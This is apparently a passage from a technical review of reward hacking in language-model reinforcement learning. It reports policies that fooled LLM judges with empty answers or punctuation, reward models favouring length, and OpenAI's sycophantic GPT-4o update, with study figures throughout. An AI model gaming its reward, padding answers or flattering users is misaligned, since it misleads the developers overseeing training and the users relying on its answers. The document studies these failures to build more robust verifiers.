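A model-based verifier usually sees the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and its yes or no becomes a reward of 1 or 0. Programs can check answers with less compute, but they reject many right ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used programs for checking mathematics answers on solutions from a strong reasoning model. About 99% or more of the answers the programs accepted were right. But on the hardest of four datasets, they rejected 12% to 22% of the right answers. One rejected "45°" because the reference answer was $\pi/4$. On a dataset that included physics and finance, they rejected 42% to 65% of the right answers.

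A language model can recognise many of these answers. Some verifiers are generative judges, and others are discriminative models, which give the verdict directly. Huang and colleagues mostly used a hybrid, in which a program checks each answer first and the model checks only those the program rejects.

The hybrid recovers right answers, but it doesn't limit the damage a bad model can do, because the model can turn any rejection into full reward. Alibaba's reward for Qwen2.5-Math did limit that damage, because its learned score could never lift a wrong answer above a right one.

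### How a 99% accurate verifier can fail

Suppose a verifier correctly judges 99% of a policy's answers when training starts, so it misjudges 1,000 of every 100,000. Once in 1,000 attempts, the policy answers with a lone punctuation mark, which the verifier always accepts. This accounts for 100 of the 1,000 errors. Fixing the flaw would raise the verifier's accuracy only to 99.1%, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal it.

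Suppose the policy's real attempts are right 30% of the time and also earn reward 30% of the time, because the verifier's other mistakes cancel out. The punctuation mark earns reward every time, so training favours it. If each update raises the odds of writing the mark by 5%, and the real attempts don't improve, the run goes like this:

| Updates | Share of responses that are the mark | Average reward | Right answers | Verifier's accuracy |
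|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 30.1% | 30.0% | 99.0% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 30.8% | 29.7% | 98.0% |
| 100 | 11.6% | 38.1% | 26.5% | 87.6% |
| 150 | 60.2% | 72.1% | 12.0% | 39.5% |
| 200 | 94.5% | 96.2% | 1.6% | 5.4% |

The verifier never changes, but its accuracy drops because training shifts the policy towards the one response the verifier always gets wrong. A developer who stopped after 50 updates would have seen nothing alarming.

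Making the flaw ten times rarer would delay this by only 47 updates, since $\log 10 / \log 1.05 \approx 47$. But training can't reinforce the response until the policy produces it. With 512 answers per update, a one-in-1,000 response appears about every other update, while a one-in-a-billion response might never appear.

An exploit must also earn more reward than a real attempt. If the verifier accepted the mark only 20% of the time, a policy that earned reward on 30% of its real attempts would earn less by using the mark every time. It could still earn more by using the mark only on problems it can't solve.

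The same verifier is under much less optimization pressure as a filter than as a reward. If a developer used the verifier once to select training examples, the mark would make up about 0.3% of the accepted answers, and a second check could remove most of those. DeepSeek's experience of filtering with V3 is therefore weak evidence of how well V3 would resist hacking as a reward.

### A policy that stopped answering

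Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a run that failed in much the same way. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with four answers to each. The judge, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had the reference answer to every question.

During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL distance rose sharply despite a KL penalty. When given 5,000 new questions, the trained policy answered 94% of them with only a short heading introducing its thought process. Most of its other responses were similar openings with no solution. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses.

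The exploit is clear, and the judge's approval shows that it earned reward. Zhao and colleagues plot response length and KL distance, not accuracy, but a policy that gives no answers can't be getting them right. Their control is weak because they don't explain how the run that didn't collapse differed from the one that did. They also show only one collapse, in a run of only 120,000 answers.

To find out how common the weakness was, the researchers tested judges on ten responses with no content, such as a blank space, a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. They paired these with questions from five test sets, and any acceptance was a mistake. The table compares the results with the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test of reference-based judging.

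| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Empty responses accepted, on average | Highest rate for one response on one test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Verifier from Su and colleagues | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Repaired 7-billion-parameter verifier | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

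The judges' accuracies are within about three points of each other, while their average acceptance of empty responses ranges from 0.1% to 80.6%.

### When the judge solves the problem itself

Among Qwen2.5 judges, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models judged well and made few false acceptances, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted more empty responses. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large judge tends to solve the problem itself and then compare the reference answer with its own solution instead of the policy's. It would then accept an empty response because its own solution matches the reference.

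They tested this idea by removing the question from the prompt. The 72-billion-parameter judge's average false-acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on the harder MATH problems. On a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Removing the question also leaves the judge unable to grade some answers. It can still match "45°" with $\pi/4$, but it can't tell whether "the second one" is right without knowing the options.

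Different prompts probably explain a large disagreement between the two studies. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty symbols in only 0.4% of cases, but their prompt for judges without special training left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense. The same model can therefore be a terrible or fairly good verifier, depending on its instructions.

Asking a judge to reason before giving its verdict didn't reliably reduce false acceptances. Zhao and colleagues had each judge write out its reasoning five times and took the majority verdict. The 72-billion-parameter judge's average false-acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the 7-billion-parameter judge's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. DeepSeek's instructions to V3 included the question, which increased the risk in these tests, and asked for an analysis first, which didn't reliably lower it. Zhao and colleagues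 didn't test V3, which may have done better.

### A better verifier that made training worse

Huang and colleagues provide stronger evidence about training because they ran controls. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty, and changed the verifier from run to run. At each checkpoint, they had GPT-4o grade the model's sampled answers to 1,000 training questions, which gave an independent measure of the same goal.

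One of the verifiers was a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to check answers. Fine-tuning improved it by the usual tests. Among answers that the program had rejected, the verifier recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

The policy hacked the judge on all three sets of training questions. The benchmark scores in the table come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show the full extent of any collapse. The first two rows use an average of six mathematics benchmarks, and the third uses GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

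| Training questions | Program only | Program plus general-verifier | Program plus their fine-tuned verifier | When the fine-tuned verifier's reward diverged from GPT-4o's grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 | About step 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 | Step 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (wider science) | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 | About step 200 |

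The DeepScaleR run passes all four checks. The training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades fell steeply, and the control run, which used the program alone, remained stable. The outputs show that the policy had learned to submit either a single symbol or a long string of gibberish as its answer. GPT-4o is an imperfect judge, but it agreed closely with people on 1,000 ordinary answers. If it also accepted some of the nonsense, the true fall was steeper than the fall in its grades.

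The GPQA-Diamond scores are less certain than the mathematics results. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The main evidence of hacking in that run is a gap between the training reward and GPT-4o's grades that reached about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Verifiers that survived

Huang and colleagues report no hacking with some of the learned verifiers in the same experiments. One was general-verifier, a publicly available 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its run on Skywork-OR1 lasted 700 steps and scored higher than the run with the program alone. Yet general-verifier did badly in both studies' tests with nonsense answers, so a policy won't necessarily find and exploit a verifier's known weakness. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the verifier accepted one stock phrase in 87% of cases on AIME problems.

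Before fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues' small model also caused no collapse on DeepScaleR. Its run reached the highest average on those questions, 57.3, although the model accepted about 24% of empty symbols in a separate test. They suggest that the policy wasn't capable enough to exploit it. A simpler possibility is that real attempts were accepted more than 24% of the time, so the exploit would have increased reward only on the hard problems. A more capable policy might learn to use the exploit only on those problems, so neither explanation means the verifier is safe.

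The best result came from xVerify-3B-Ia, a discriminative verifier with 3 billion parameters. In separate tests, it accepted at most about 1% of the nonsense answers of each main kind. During training on DeepScaleR, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades through step 550, about 100 steps past the point where the fine-tuned verifier had failed. The policy's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose to 21.7% and didn't collapse.

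Huang and colleagues recommend discriminative verifiers because they don't write out reasoning that a misleading answer could influence. That is plausible, but we can't isolate the cause from this run. xVerify was twice as large as the fine-tuned verifier and had different training data, and general-verifier wasn't hacked even though it wrote out its reasoning.

These runs were longer than their step counts suggest, because each step used 8,192 answers. The run with xVerify covered about 4.5 million answers, and the 700-step runs about 5.7 million. DeepSeek's supplement in *Nature* describes a run of just over 10,000 steps on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 512 answers per step, or about 5.1 million in total. The verifiers that held up therefore did so for about as many answers as one of DeepSeek's own long runs used. The runs weren't necessarily equally demanding, though, because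 DeepSeek's policy was larger and the two teams grouped answers into updates differently.

In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied reference-based rewards beyond mathematics, to medicine, chemistry, psychology, economics and education. They trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier, and policies trained with their method clearly outperformed Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on free-form questions. This is good evidence that such rewards can teach useful skills where a text-matching program would struggle, but weaker evidence about hacking, because a final score doesn't show whether the reward and real performance rose together throughout training.

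Su and colleagues also found that different language models gave very consistent verdicts when they had expert-written references. This is encouraging for ordinary answers, but agreement doesn't protect against mistakes the models share. Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B both made the serious mistake of accepting most empty responses.

Su and colleagues' own verifier did much better in Zhao and colleagues' tests, although its training labels came from Qwen2.5-72B. Those labels were for real attempts at questions, which the larger model could usually judge well. The verifier accepted no empty response more than 11.5% of the time, so a policy that could answer even a fifth of the questions correctly would get more reward by trying to answer them.

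*Reasoning over mathematical objects (2026)* also favours learned verifiers. It compared policies trained with a program as the verifier against policies trained with a model as the verifier, and found that using a strong model mattered much more when the training answers were hard to check. ByteDance trained Seed1.5-Thinking with reference-based verifiers, so at least one large developer considered them good enough for a flagship project, but this doesn't show how well they resisted hacking.

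### Can training repair a weak verifier?

Zhao and colleagues repaired Su and colleagues' recipe by adding 20,000 examples of responses that a verifier should reject. They had GPT-4o-mini solve questions step by step, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled it wrong. They fine-tuned new verifiers on these examples and Su and colleagues' original 160,000.

The 7-billion-parameter version almost never accepted the ten test responses, none of which had been in its training data. It also agreed with human graders about as often as GPT-4o did, so it wasn't just rejecting everything.

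Zhao and colleagues conclude that developers can safely use the repaired verifiers in reinforcement learning, but they tested the verifiers only on fixed responses and report no training run that used them. The 20,000 examples also cover only the beginnings of solutions. The researchers suggest studying phrases from later in a solution, such as those that introduce a check of the work.

Banning specific phrases would be an even weaker fix. Zhao and colleagues searched a large collection of sentences for ones similar to their English test phrases and quickly found new responses that fooled GPT-4o, including one that worked on half of the GSM8K questions.

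### What remains of DeepSeek's exception

DeepSeek's exception doesn't hold in general. The judge in Zhao and colleagues' run was given every reference answer and still rewarded a policy that had stopped answering. Restricting such judges to short answers, as DeepSeek advises, doesn't solve the problem either. GSM8K answers are single numbers, yet Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty responses to GSM8K questions 87.6% of the time when its prompt included the question.

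DeepSeek may still be right about the judges it used, since some learned verifiers survived long runs. The collapses support the developers' warning about particular verifiers, but not about neural scorers in general. A developer would have to test each verifier, together with its prompt, on both ordinary answers and deliberate nonsense, and keep checking its verdicts during training.

A reference answer makes hacking harder. In the earlier experiment where the judge had no reference answer, the policy could earn reward with a wrong solution that looked right. In the two collapses where the judge had one, the policy mostly submitted no real answer. A program could reject many such responses before they reached the judge by requiring a number or a valid expression wherever the question calls for one. That check would be simple in mathematics but much harder for free-form answers in medicine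 or economics, where developers have the most to gain from a learned verifier.

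## How much of the exploitation is length and style?

On free-form tasks, a scorer has to judge an answer's length as well as its content. In *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the Chinese company MiniMax reports that its generative judges preferred longer outputs even when a shorter one may have been better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* groups length with formatting, politeness and flattery as surface features that tend to accompany high scores. Most of the numbers concern length because it is by far the easiest of these to count.

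### How a mild preference becomes a slope

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) splits a learned score into two parts. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of length $|y|$, the split is

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

where $r^*$ is the score the answer deserves and $b$ is a bonus for length.

The length bonus can come from a small imbalance in the training pairs. Suppose the preferred response is the longer one in 63% of pairs, and a reward model learns only this pattern. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the longer response scores 0.54 points higher, because $\sigma(0.54) \approx 0.63$. If the two responses typically differ by 50 tokens and the model spreads the margin evenly across them, each extra token adds about 0.011 points. A response 500 tokens longer than the other would then score 5.4 points higher, and the reward model would give it a more than 99% chance of being preferred,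 although no labeller had compared responses that differed so much in length.

GRPO favours the longer answers in every group, however long the average has become, so the policy keeps climbing this slope.

Real reward models do tend to score longer outputs higher. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 outputs with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and the scores rose strongly with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) adds that the relation isn't linear, so subtracting a fixed amount per token can leave some of the bias.

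### A test for length exploitation

A correlation between reward and length can be harmless. For example, an answer that explains both likely causes of an error message is longer and more useful than one that explains only the first. Length is exploited when the reward rises because answers get longer, while answers of a given length don't improve. Even then, the longer answers could be better overall, so it also helps to check whether readers prefer them.

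Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gain came from length. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three preference datasets: WebGPT (long answers to questions, labelled by humans), Stack (technical questions, labelled by upvotes) and RLCD (conversations, labelled by machine). They grouped the answers from before and after training by length, in 20-token bands, and measured how much the reward rose within each band.

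| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred response is longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of score and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
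| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from longer answers. The exact share is uncertain because the answers from before and after training hardly overlap in length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, 15% of the gain remained when answers of similar length were compared. The Stack answers were already near the length limit, so the policy had less room to increase its reward by writing more.

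WebGPT's pairs had the smallest length imbalance, but its reward model's scores correlated most strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models learned little from most pairs, and that the models' confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. Removing pairs to balance the length differences eliminated the correlation on Stack but only reduced it from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD. DeepSeek's length-matched pairs therefore don't guarantee that its helpfulness model was free of length bias.

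### A reward that measured only length

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores content:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length $L$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, so an answer of 78 tokens received a reward of 0.5 and one of 156 received 1. This reward did about as well as the learned ones (last row of the table). With 500 test prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the small differences between the two kinds of reward could easily be due to chance.

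Length alone does not explain the preferences of the judges, a panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models. The length-only policy averaged 118 tokens on WebGPT, about half as many as the policy with the learned reward. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers, at 141 tokens, but a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the policy had to be more descriptive to reach the target length. Without the penalty, the length-only win rate dropped to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

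Training on the learned rewards apparently taught these policies little that a reward for length alone couldn't, but it did no measured harm. Win rates rose on all three datasets, so the runs fail the second check. The best evidence of exploitation is a WebGPT run with a rescaled reward. Its answers averaged 128 tokens, compared with 230 for the standard policy, and earned 0.30 points less reward, yet the judges rated the two policies about equal. The standard policy's extra hundred tokens had earned reward without making the answers any better. On RLCD, the policy trained with the rescaled reward won only 41% of comparisons with the standard policy, so the reward it lost there had reflected some improvement in quality.

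### A separate score for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to remove the bias from the reward model itself. Their model produces two scores, $r^Q$ for quality and $r^L$ for length, and learns to predict people's preferences from the sum. An extra term in the loss pushes length out of the first score and into the second:

$$|\rho(r^Q, |y|)| - \rho(r^L, |y|)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch. Reinforcement learning then uses only $r^Q$. On held-out pairs, the correlation between the quality score and length was −0.03, and accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model.

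The near-zero correlation overstates ODIN's success. The longer response was the preferred one in 66% of the test pairs. The ordinary reward model ranked 87% of those pairs correctly, but only 39% of the pairs in which the shorter response was preferred. ODIN ranked 82% and 45% correctly. It therefore still gave the longer response the higher score in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. A score can be uncorrelated with length across a mix of prompts and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares answers to the same prompt.

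ODIN did improve the policies, however. Chen and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B with two algorithms and compared policies whose answers had about the same average length, so that a judge's preference for long answers couldn't decide the result. Eight college students preferred the ODIN policies to ones trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty, by a margin that grew with length. This is good evidence that the ordinary reward model partly rewarded length instead of quality. The longest runs lasted 702 steps, and the comparison doesn't establish that the ordinary policies got worse during training.

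### When longer answers scored worse

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, report a clearer case. They trained two Qwen3 models, with their reasoning mode off, against an 8-billion-parameter preference reward model. Some runs used the learned reward $R$ alone. Others multiplied it by a factor that shrinks as an answer's length $\ell$ grows relative to the group average $\bar{\ell}$:

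$$\hat{R} = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

With the chosen $\alpha = 0.33$, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. The longer answer needs a score about 25% higher before the penalty to earn the same reward.

| Model and chat test | Before training | Learned reward alone | With length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 66.6 (1,139 tokens) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
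| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737 tokens) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 77.2 (1,171 tokens) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 50.2 (778 tokens) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |

On AlpacaEval, the smaller model's answers became almost three times as long and its score fell by six points, while the run with length control improved. This nearly passes all four checks, although the rising reward curve that Li and colleagues plot is for the larger model. But the smaller model whose answers grew longer also gained 19 points on Arena-Hard-Auto. The benchmarks may treat length differently, since AlpacaEval has a version that corrects for it. Length control did not hurt scores on either benchmark, so most of the added length was unnecessary.

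### What developers saw in their own runs

MiniMax scored open-ended answers by having a generative judge compare each with a reference answer and award −1, 0 or 1. Before training the policy, it tried to reduce the judge's length bias by varying the lengths and quality of the judge's training data, adding adversarial examples and changing the judge's architecture. Training a policy against these judges still frequently led to length bias. MiniMax therefore watches for answers that get longer without gains in task success or depth of reasoning, and recalibrates the judge when it finds them.

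This first-hand account from a large run fits the other evidence that a judge's accuracy on fixed responses doesn't predict how reliable it will be in training. But *MiniMax-M1* includes no figures for the bias, the growth in length or the number of recalibrations.

OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind involved agreeableness. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

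OpenAI's tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Only some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. So a developer can find that users like a model more and still have trained a worse one. OpenAI doesn't say whether a neural network turned the ratings into rewards, and it changed several things at once, so we can't isolate the effect of a learned reward.

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a much narrower habit, ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, to one reward. These mentions had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Replies in the optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all replies but contained two-thirds of the goblin mentions. OpenAI compared outputs for the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and the reward for that personality favoured outputs containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets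 it audited.

The habit then spread to samples without the Nerdy prompt. As creature words became more common in training samples with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in those without it, although the reward applied only to samples with the prompt. OpenAI suspects that reusing the model's outputs as fine-tuning data reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI found many creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data.

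| Account | Proxy reward rises | Independent measure falls | Control run | Exploit in the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's judge | Implied, no figures | Not shown | None reported | Longer outputs |
| GPT-4o update | Not reported | Some testers uneasy; other tests looked good | None reported | Flattery |
| Nerdy personality | Creature words scored higher | Not shown | None reported | Goblins and gremlins |

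The goblin audit has the strongest evidence of an exploit but the least sign of damage. A policy can learn a rewarded habit without becoming less capable.

### Longer reasoning can be better reasoning

When a model is learning to reason, the developer may want its outputs to get longer. MiniMax, for example, raised its output limit in stages from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens so that its model could reason for longer.

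In Li and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, the reward came from an answer check, which has no learned bias toward long text. Training still lengthened a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. With length control, solutions averaged 1,764 tokens and accuracy was 94.0%. Outputs can therefore grow without improving accuracy even when the scorer isn't biased toward length, so growth alone is poor evidence that a policy has hacked a learned reward.

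Cutting response length too much substantially lowers accuracy on harder problems. Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a limit of 4,000 tokens, and it scored 32.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 41.0% without the limit. On MATH-500, the limit lowered the score by less than a point.

NVIDIA faced the same ambiguity when it trained Nemotron 3 Nano on a judge's scores, because most of the added length was in reasoning that the judge wasn't shown. NVIDIA added a bonus for answers shorter than others in their group. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that verbosity fell by 30% with no loss of accuracy, so much of that reasoning was probably unnecessary. A developer can check this against known answers in mathematics, but for advice or fiction it has to rely on another judge, which may also give longer answers higher scores.

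### Does length control delay hacking or change its form?

Length penalties can create a new exploit. If a developer subtracts a fixed amount per token, a policy can raise its reward by writing less, even if the answer gets worse. Li and colleagues found that this shortcut damaged performance at every penalty weight they tried. Such a penalty would have given the policy that answered mathematics problems with "Thank you." an even larger advantage over policies that wrote longer answers.

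A bonus for brevity can also make training discourage a better-than-average answer when learned scores are close together. Suppose an answer beats its group's average quality by 0.05 but gets no bonus, while the group's average bonus is 0.06. The answer's advantage is then negative. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, applied Li and colleagues' method to stored answers and found that it reversed the sign of about 12% of advantages. Their own method calculates advantages from quality alone, then adds a bonus only to shorter answers whose advantage is already positive.

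They trained two models for 1,000 steps against the reward model that Li and colleagues used. The average below covers instruction following (IFBench), difficult chat requests and creative writing.

| Model and measure | Before training | Learned reward alone | With length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, average | 20.5 (3,792 tokens) | 32.0 (4,207) | 32.3 (2,845) |
| Qwen3-4B, IFBench | 29.2 | 26.9 | 26.0 |
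| GLM-4.7-Flash, average | 43.0 (6,571 tokens) | 60.3 (7,199) | 60.0 (4,904) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, IFBench | 53.0 | 40.1 | 39.0 |

The average gains hardly depended on length, since they remained when outputs became about a quarter shorter than before training. But instruction following got worse, by 13 points for GLM-4.7-Flash, and length control didn't restore it, so verbosity wasn't the cause. The training prompts included instruction following, so the reward was meant to improve it, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish an exploit.

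NVIDIA saw something similar in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), after about 800 steps of training against a learned reward with no KL penalty. The settings encouraged shorter answers, and NVIDIA credits much of the improvement in quality to less verbosity and repetition. But scores fell on IFEval, another test of instruction following. NVIDIA attributes the drop mainly to overlap between the training prompts and the test, but adds that the qualities its reward model scores highly can conflict with strict instructions.

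Rafailov and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether length control prevents overoptimization. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the Reddit summaries with and without a correction for length. In both cases, quality rose and then fell as KL distance grew, and they say the correction may have made the decline worse. At small KL distances, the corrected model did worse than the standard one. They conclude that a policy can exploit features other than length, but they don't identify which ones. As in their other runs, there was no separate reward model to exploit.

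They also found that smaller models relied on length more than larger ones did. If that holds for reinforcement learning, length would account for less of the exploitation in a model the size of R1 than in the 7-billion-parameter models of 2023.

None of these experiments shows that length control delays hacking. Showing that would take two long runs against the same reward model, one with length control and one without, in which quality peaked later in the controlled run. Nor has anyone observed a policy switching to a new exploit after longer responses stopped increasing its reward. The losses in instruction following appeared both with and without length control in Weng and colleagues' runs, so they look like a separate problem that was there all along.

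Developers are still adjusting these controls by hand. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) reports that both the reasoning and the final answers grew considerably more verbose during training. Stronger length penalties helped reduce this, but accuracy improved when the developers alternately tightened and loosened the controls, which suggests that some of the length was useful.

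## Is retraining the reward model too expensive?

Length controls deal with one known exploit. Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs could also correct exploits that the developer hasn't noticed. In the revised *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek objected that retraining takes "substantial computational resources" and complicates the pipeline, but it didn't quantify either.

### Why fresh labels help

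When a reward model scores bad answers too highly, reinforcement learning makes those answers more common and therefore easier to find. In the hypothetical run with the flawed verifier, a sample of 1,000 responses would have contained about one that was just a punctuation mark before training, and 116 after 100 updates. A labeller could easily miss one such response but would probably notice 116. Retraining the reward model on those labels would remove the reward for that exploit. The policy might then find another, so the developer would have to keep sampling, labelling and retraining.

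Liu and colleagues divide the costs of reward models into annotation, training, scoring and maintenance. They note that process reward models need expensive labels for each step, and that generative judges are slower to run.

Labels are cheap when a program can check the answers, because the program can label every output during the run. But then the developer can use the program's checks as the reward and may not need a reward model. For essays or advice, where a learned reward is hard to avoid, a person or another model has to judge the new outputs.

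### An estimate from DeepSeek's own figures

DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model in 258 updates, making one pass over 66,000 pairs of responses. With each response limited to 8,192 tokens, that is at most 1.1 billion tokens. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 512 outputs each, or about 5.3 million outputs. DeepSeek plots their average length but doesn't state it. The mathematics examples it later used for fine-tuning averaged 6,094 tokens, but R1-Zero's outputs were much shorter early in training. Assuming an average of 5,000 tokens, the whole run comes to about 27 billion.

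If DeepSeek had trained a new reward model every 400 steps, as often as it replaced R1-Zero's reference policy, it would have needed 26 of them, including the one at the start.

| Assumed length of each response in the reward model's data | One reward model, share of R1-Zero's tokens | 26 reward models, share of R1-Zero's tokens | 26 reward models, rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,420 tokens (average of DeepSeek's general fine-tuning examples) | 0.7% | 18% | $22,000 |
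| 5,000 tokens (same as assumed for R1-Zero) | 2.5% | 64% | $78,000 |
| 8,192 tokens (the limit) | 4.1% | 106% | $128,000 |

The last column assumes, by a common rule of thumb, that running a token through a network takes two operations per active parameter and training on it takes six. Each of R1-Zero's tokens takes about ten, because the policy generates it (two), the reference policy scores it (two) and the policy then trains on it (six). The helpfulness model has the same architecture as R1, so its operations should cost about the same. DeepSeek puts R1-Zero's cost at $202,000.

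By this estimate, a single retraining would have cost at most about $5,000. Retraining every 400 steps would have been a significant expense, between a tenth and two-thirds of the cost of R1-Zero. The estimate depends on the assumed output length, and the figures in the first and last rows would double if R1-Zero's outputs averaged 2,500 tokens.

DeepSeek's cost table can't settle the matter, because it has no separate line for reward models.

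### What the estimate leaves out

The most important omission is that a reward model for reasoning might need far more data than one for helpfulness. Alibaba trained the reward model for Qwen2.5-Math on about 3.7 million solutions, 28 times as many responses as DeepSeek used. If each solution were 5,000 tokens long, training on that many would cost about $84,000, and doing so 26 times would cost more than $2 million, eleven times what R1-Zero cost. A developer could avoid most of this cost by continuing to train the existing reward model on only the new examples, but would then need to check that it still scored older kinds of answer correctly.

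The table also leaves out the cost of labelling. DeepSeek had V3 judge each helpfulness pair four times. If each judgment used 5,000 input and output tokens in total, labelling 66,000 pairs would cost about $2,000. The true cost would be higher because V3 must also have judged pairs that DeepSeek discarded for lacking a clear difference in score. Still, DeepSeek spent only about $10,000 creating its 800,000 fine-tuning examples, so machine labels were probably affordable, though human labels would cost more.

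Scoring costs more than any single retraining. A reward model the size of R1 would add two operations to the ten for each of R1-Zero's tokens, or about $40,000 over the run. DeepSeek would pay this even if it never retrained the reward model. It had chosen GRPO partly to avoid the memory and computation of another full-size network, the value model that PPO uses to predict future reward.

Complexity is harder to quantify. DeepSeek's software could already load a reward model to score outputs, and could train a second network alongside the policy when an algorithm required it. Retraining would still add a cycle of sampling, labelling, training, testing and replacement. GRPO would cancel out a change in the reward's zero point or scale, but engineers could no longer compare reward curves from before and after a replacement. If performance dropped, they would have to work out whether the policy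 or the new reward model had caused it. This is a plausible reason to prefer an answer checker, but the extra burden is mainly engineers' time, and DeepSeek doesn't say how much it would take.

### Repeated rounds of feedback

In 2022, Anthropic used fresh human feedback to update its reward models and policies about once a week (Bai et al., 2022). Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) that the aim was to fix reward models that were unreliable at high scores, where they had little data. Each new policy started again from the original fine-tuned model. Anthropic could evidently afford the human labels, but it was training on chat replies, which are much shorter than long chains of reasoning.

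Wolf and colleagues tested the method in a simulation, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. In each of four rounds, this large model compared answers that the current policy gave to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a small proxy reward model on these comparisons, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

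In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL distance passed about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at large distances. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank but didn't disappear, and most methods improved little after the third round. The experiment meets the first three checks, since the proxy score kept rising in the first round while the gold score collapsed, and policies trained with the later proxies avoided that collapse. Because the analysis concerns scores, it doesn't identify what the policies were exploiting.

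One version used only the newest 1,000 comparisons in each round, so its last reward model had no more data than its first, but the policy still avoided the collapse. This is good evidence that labels on the policy's recent outputs help because they are recent, not only because they add data.

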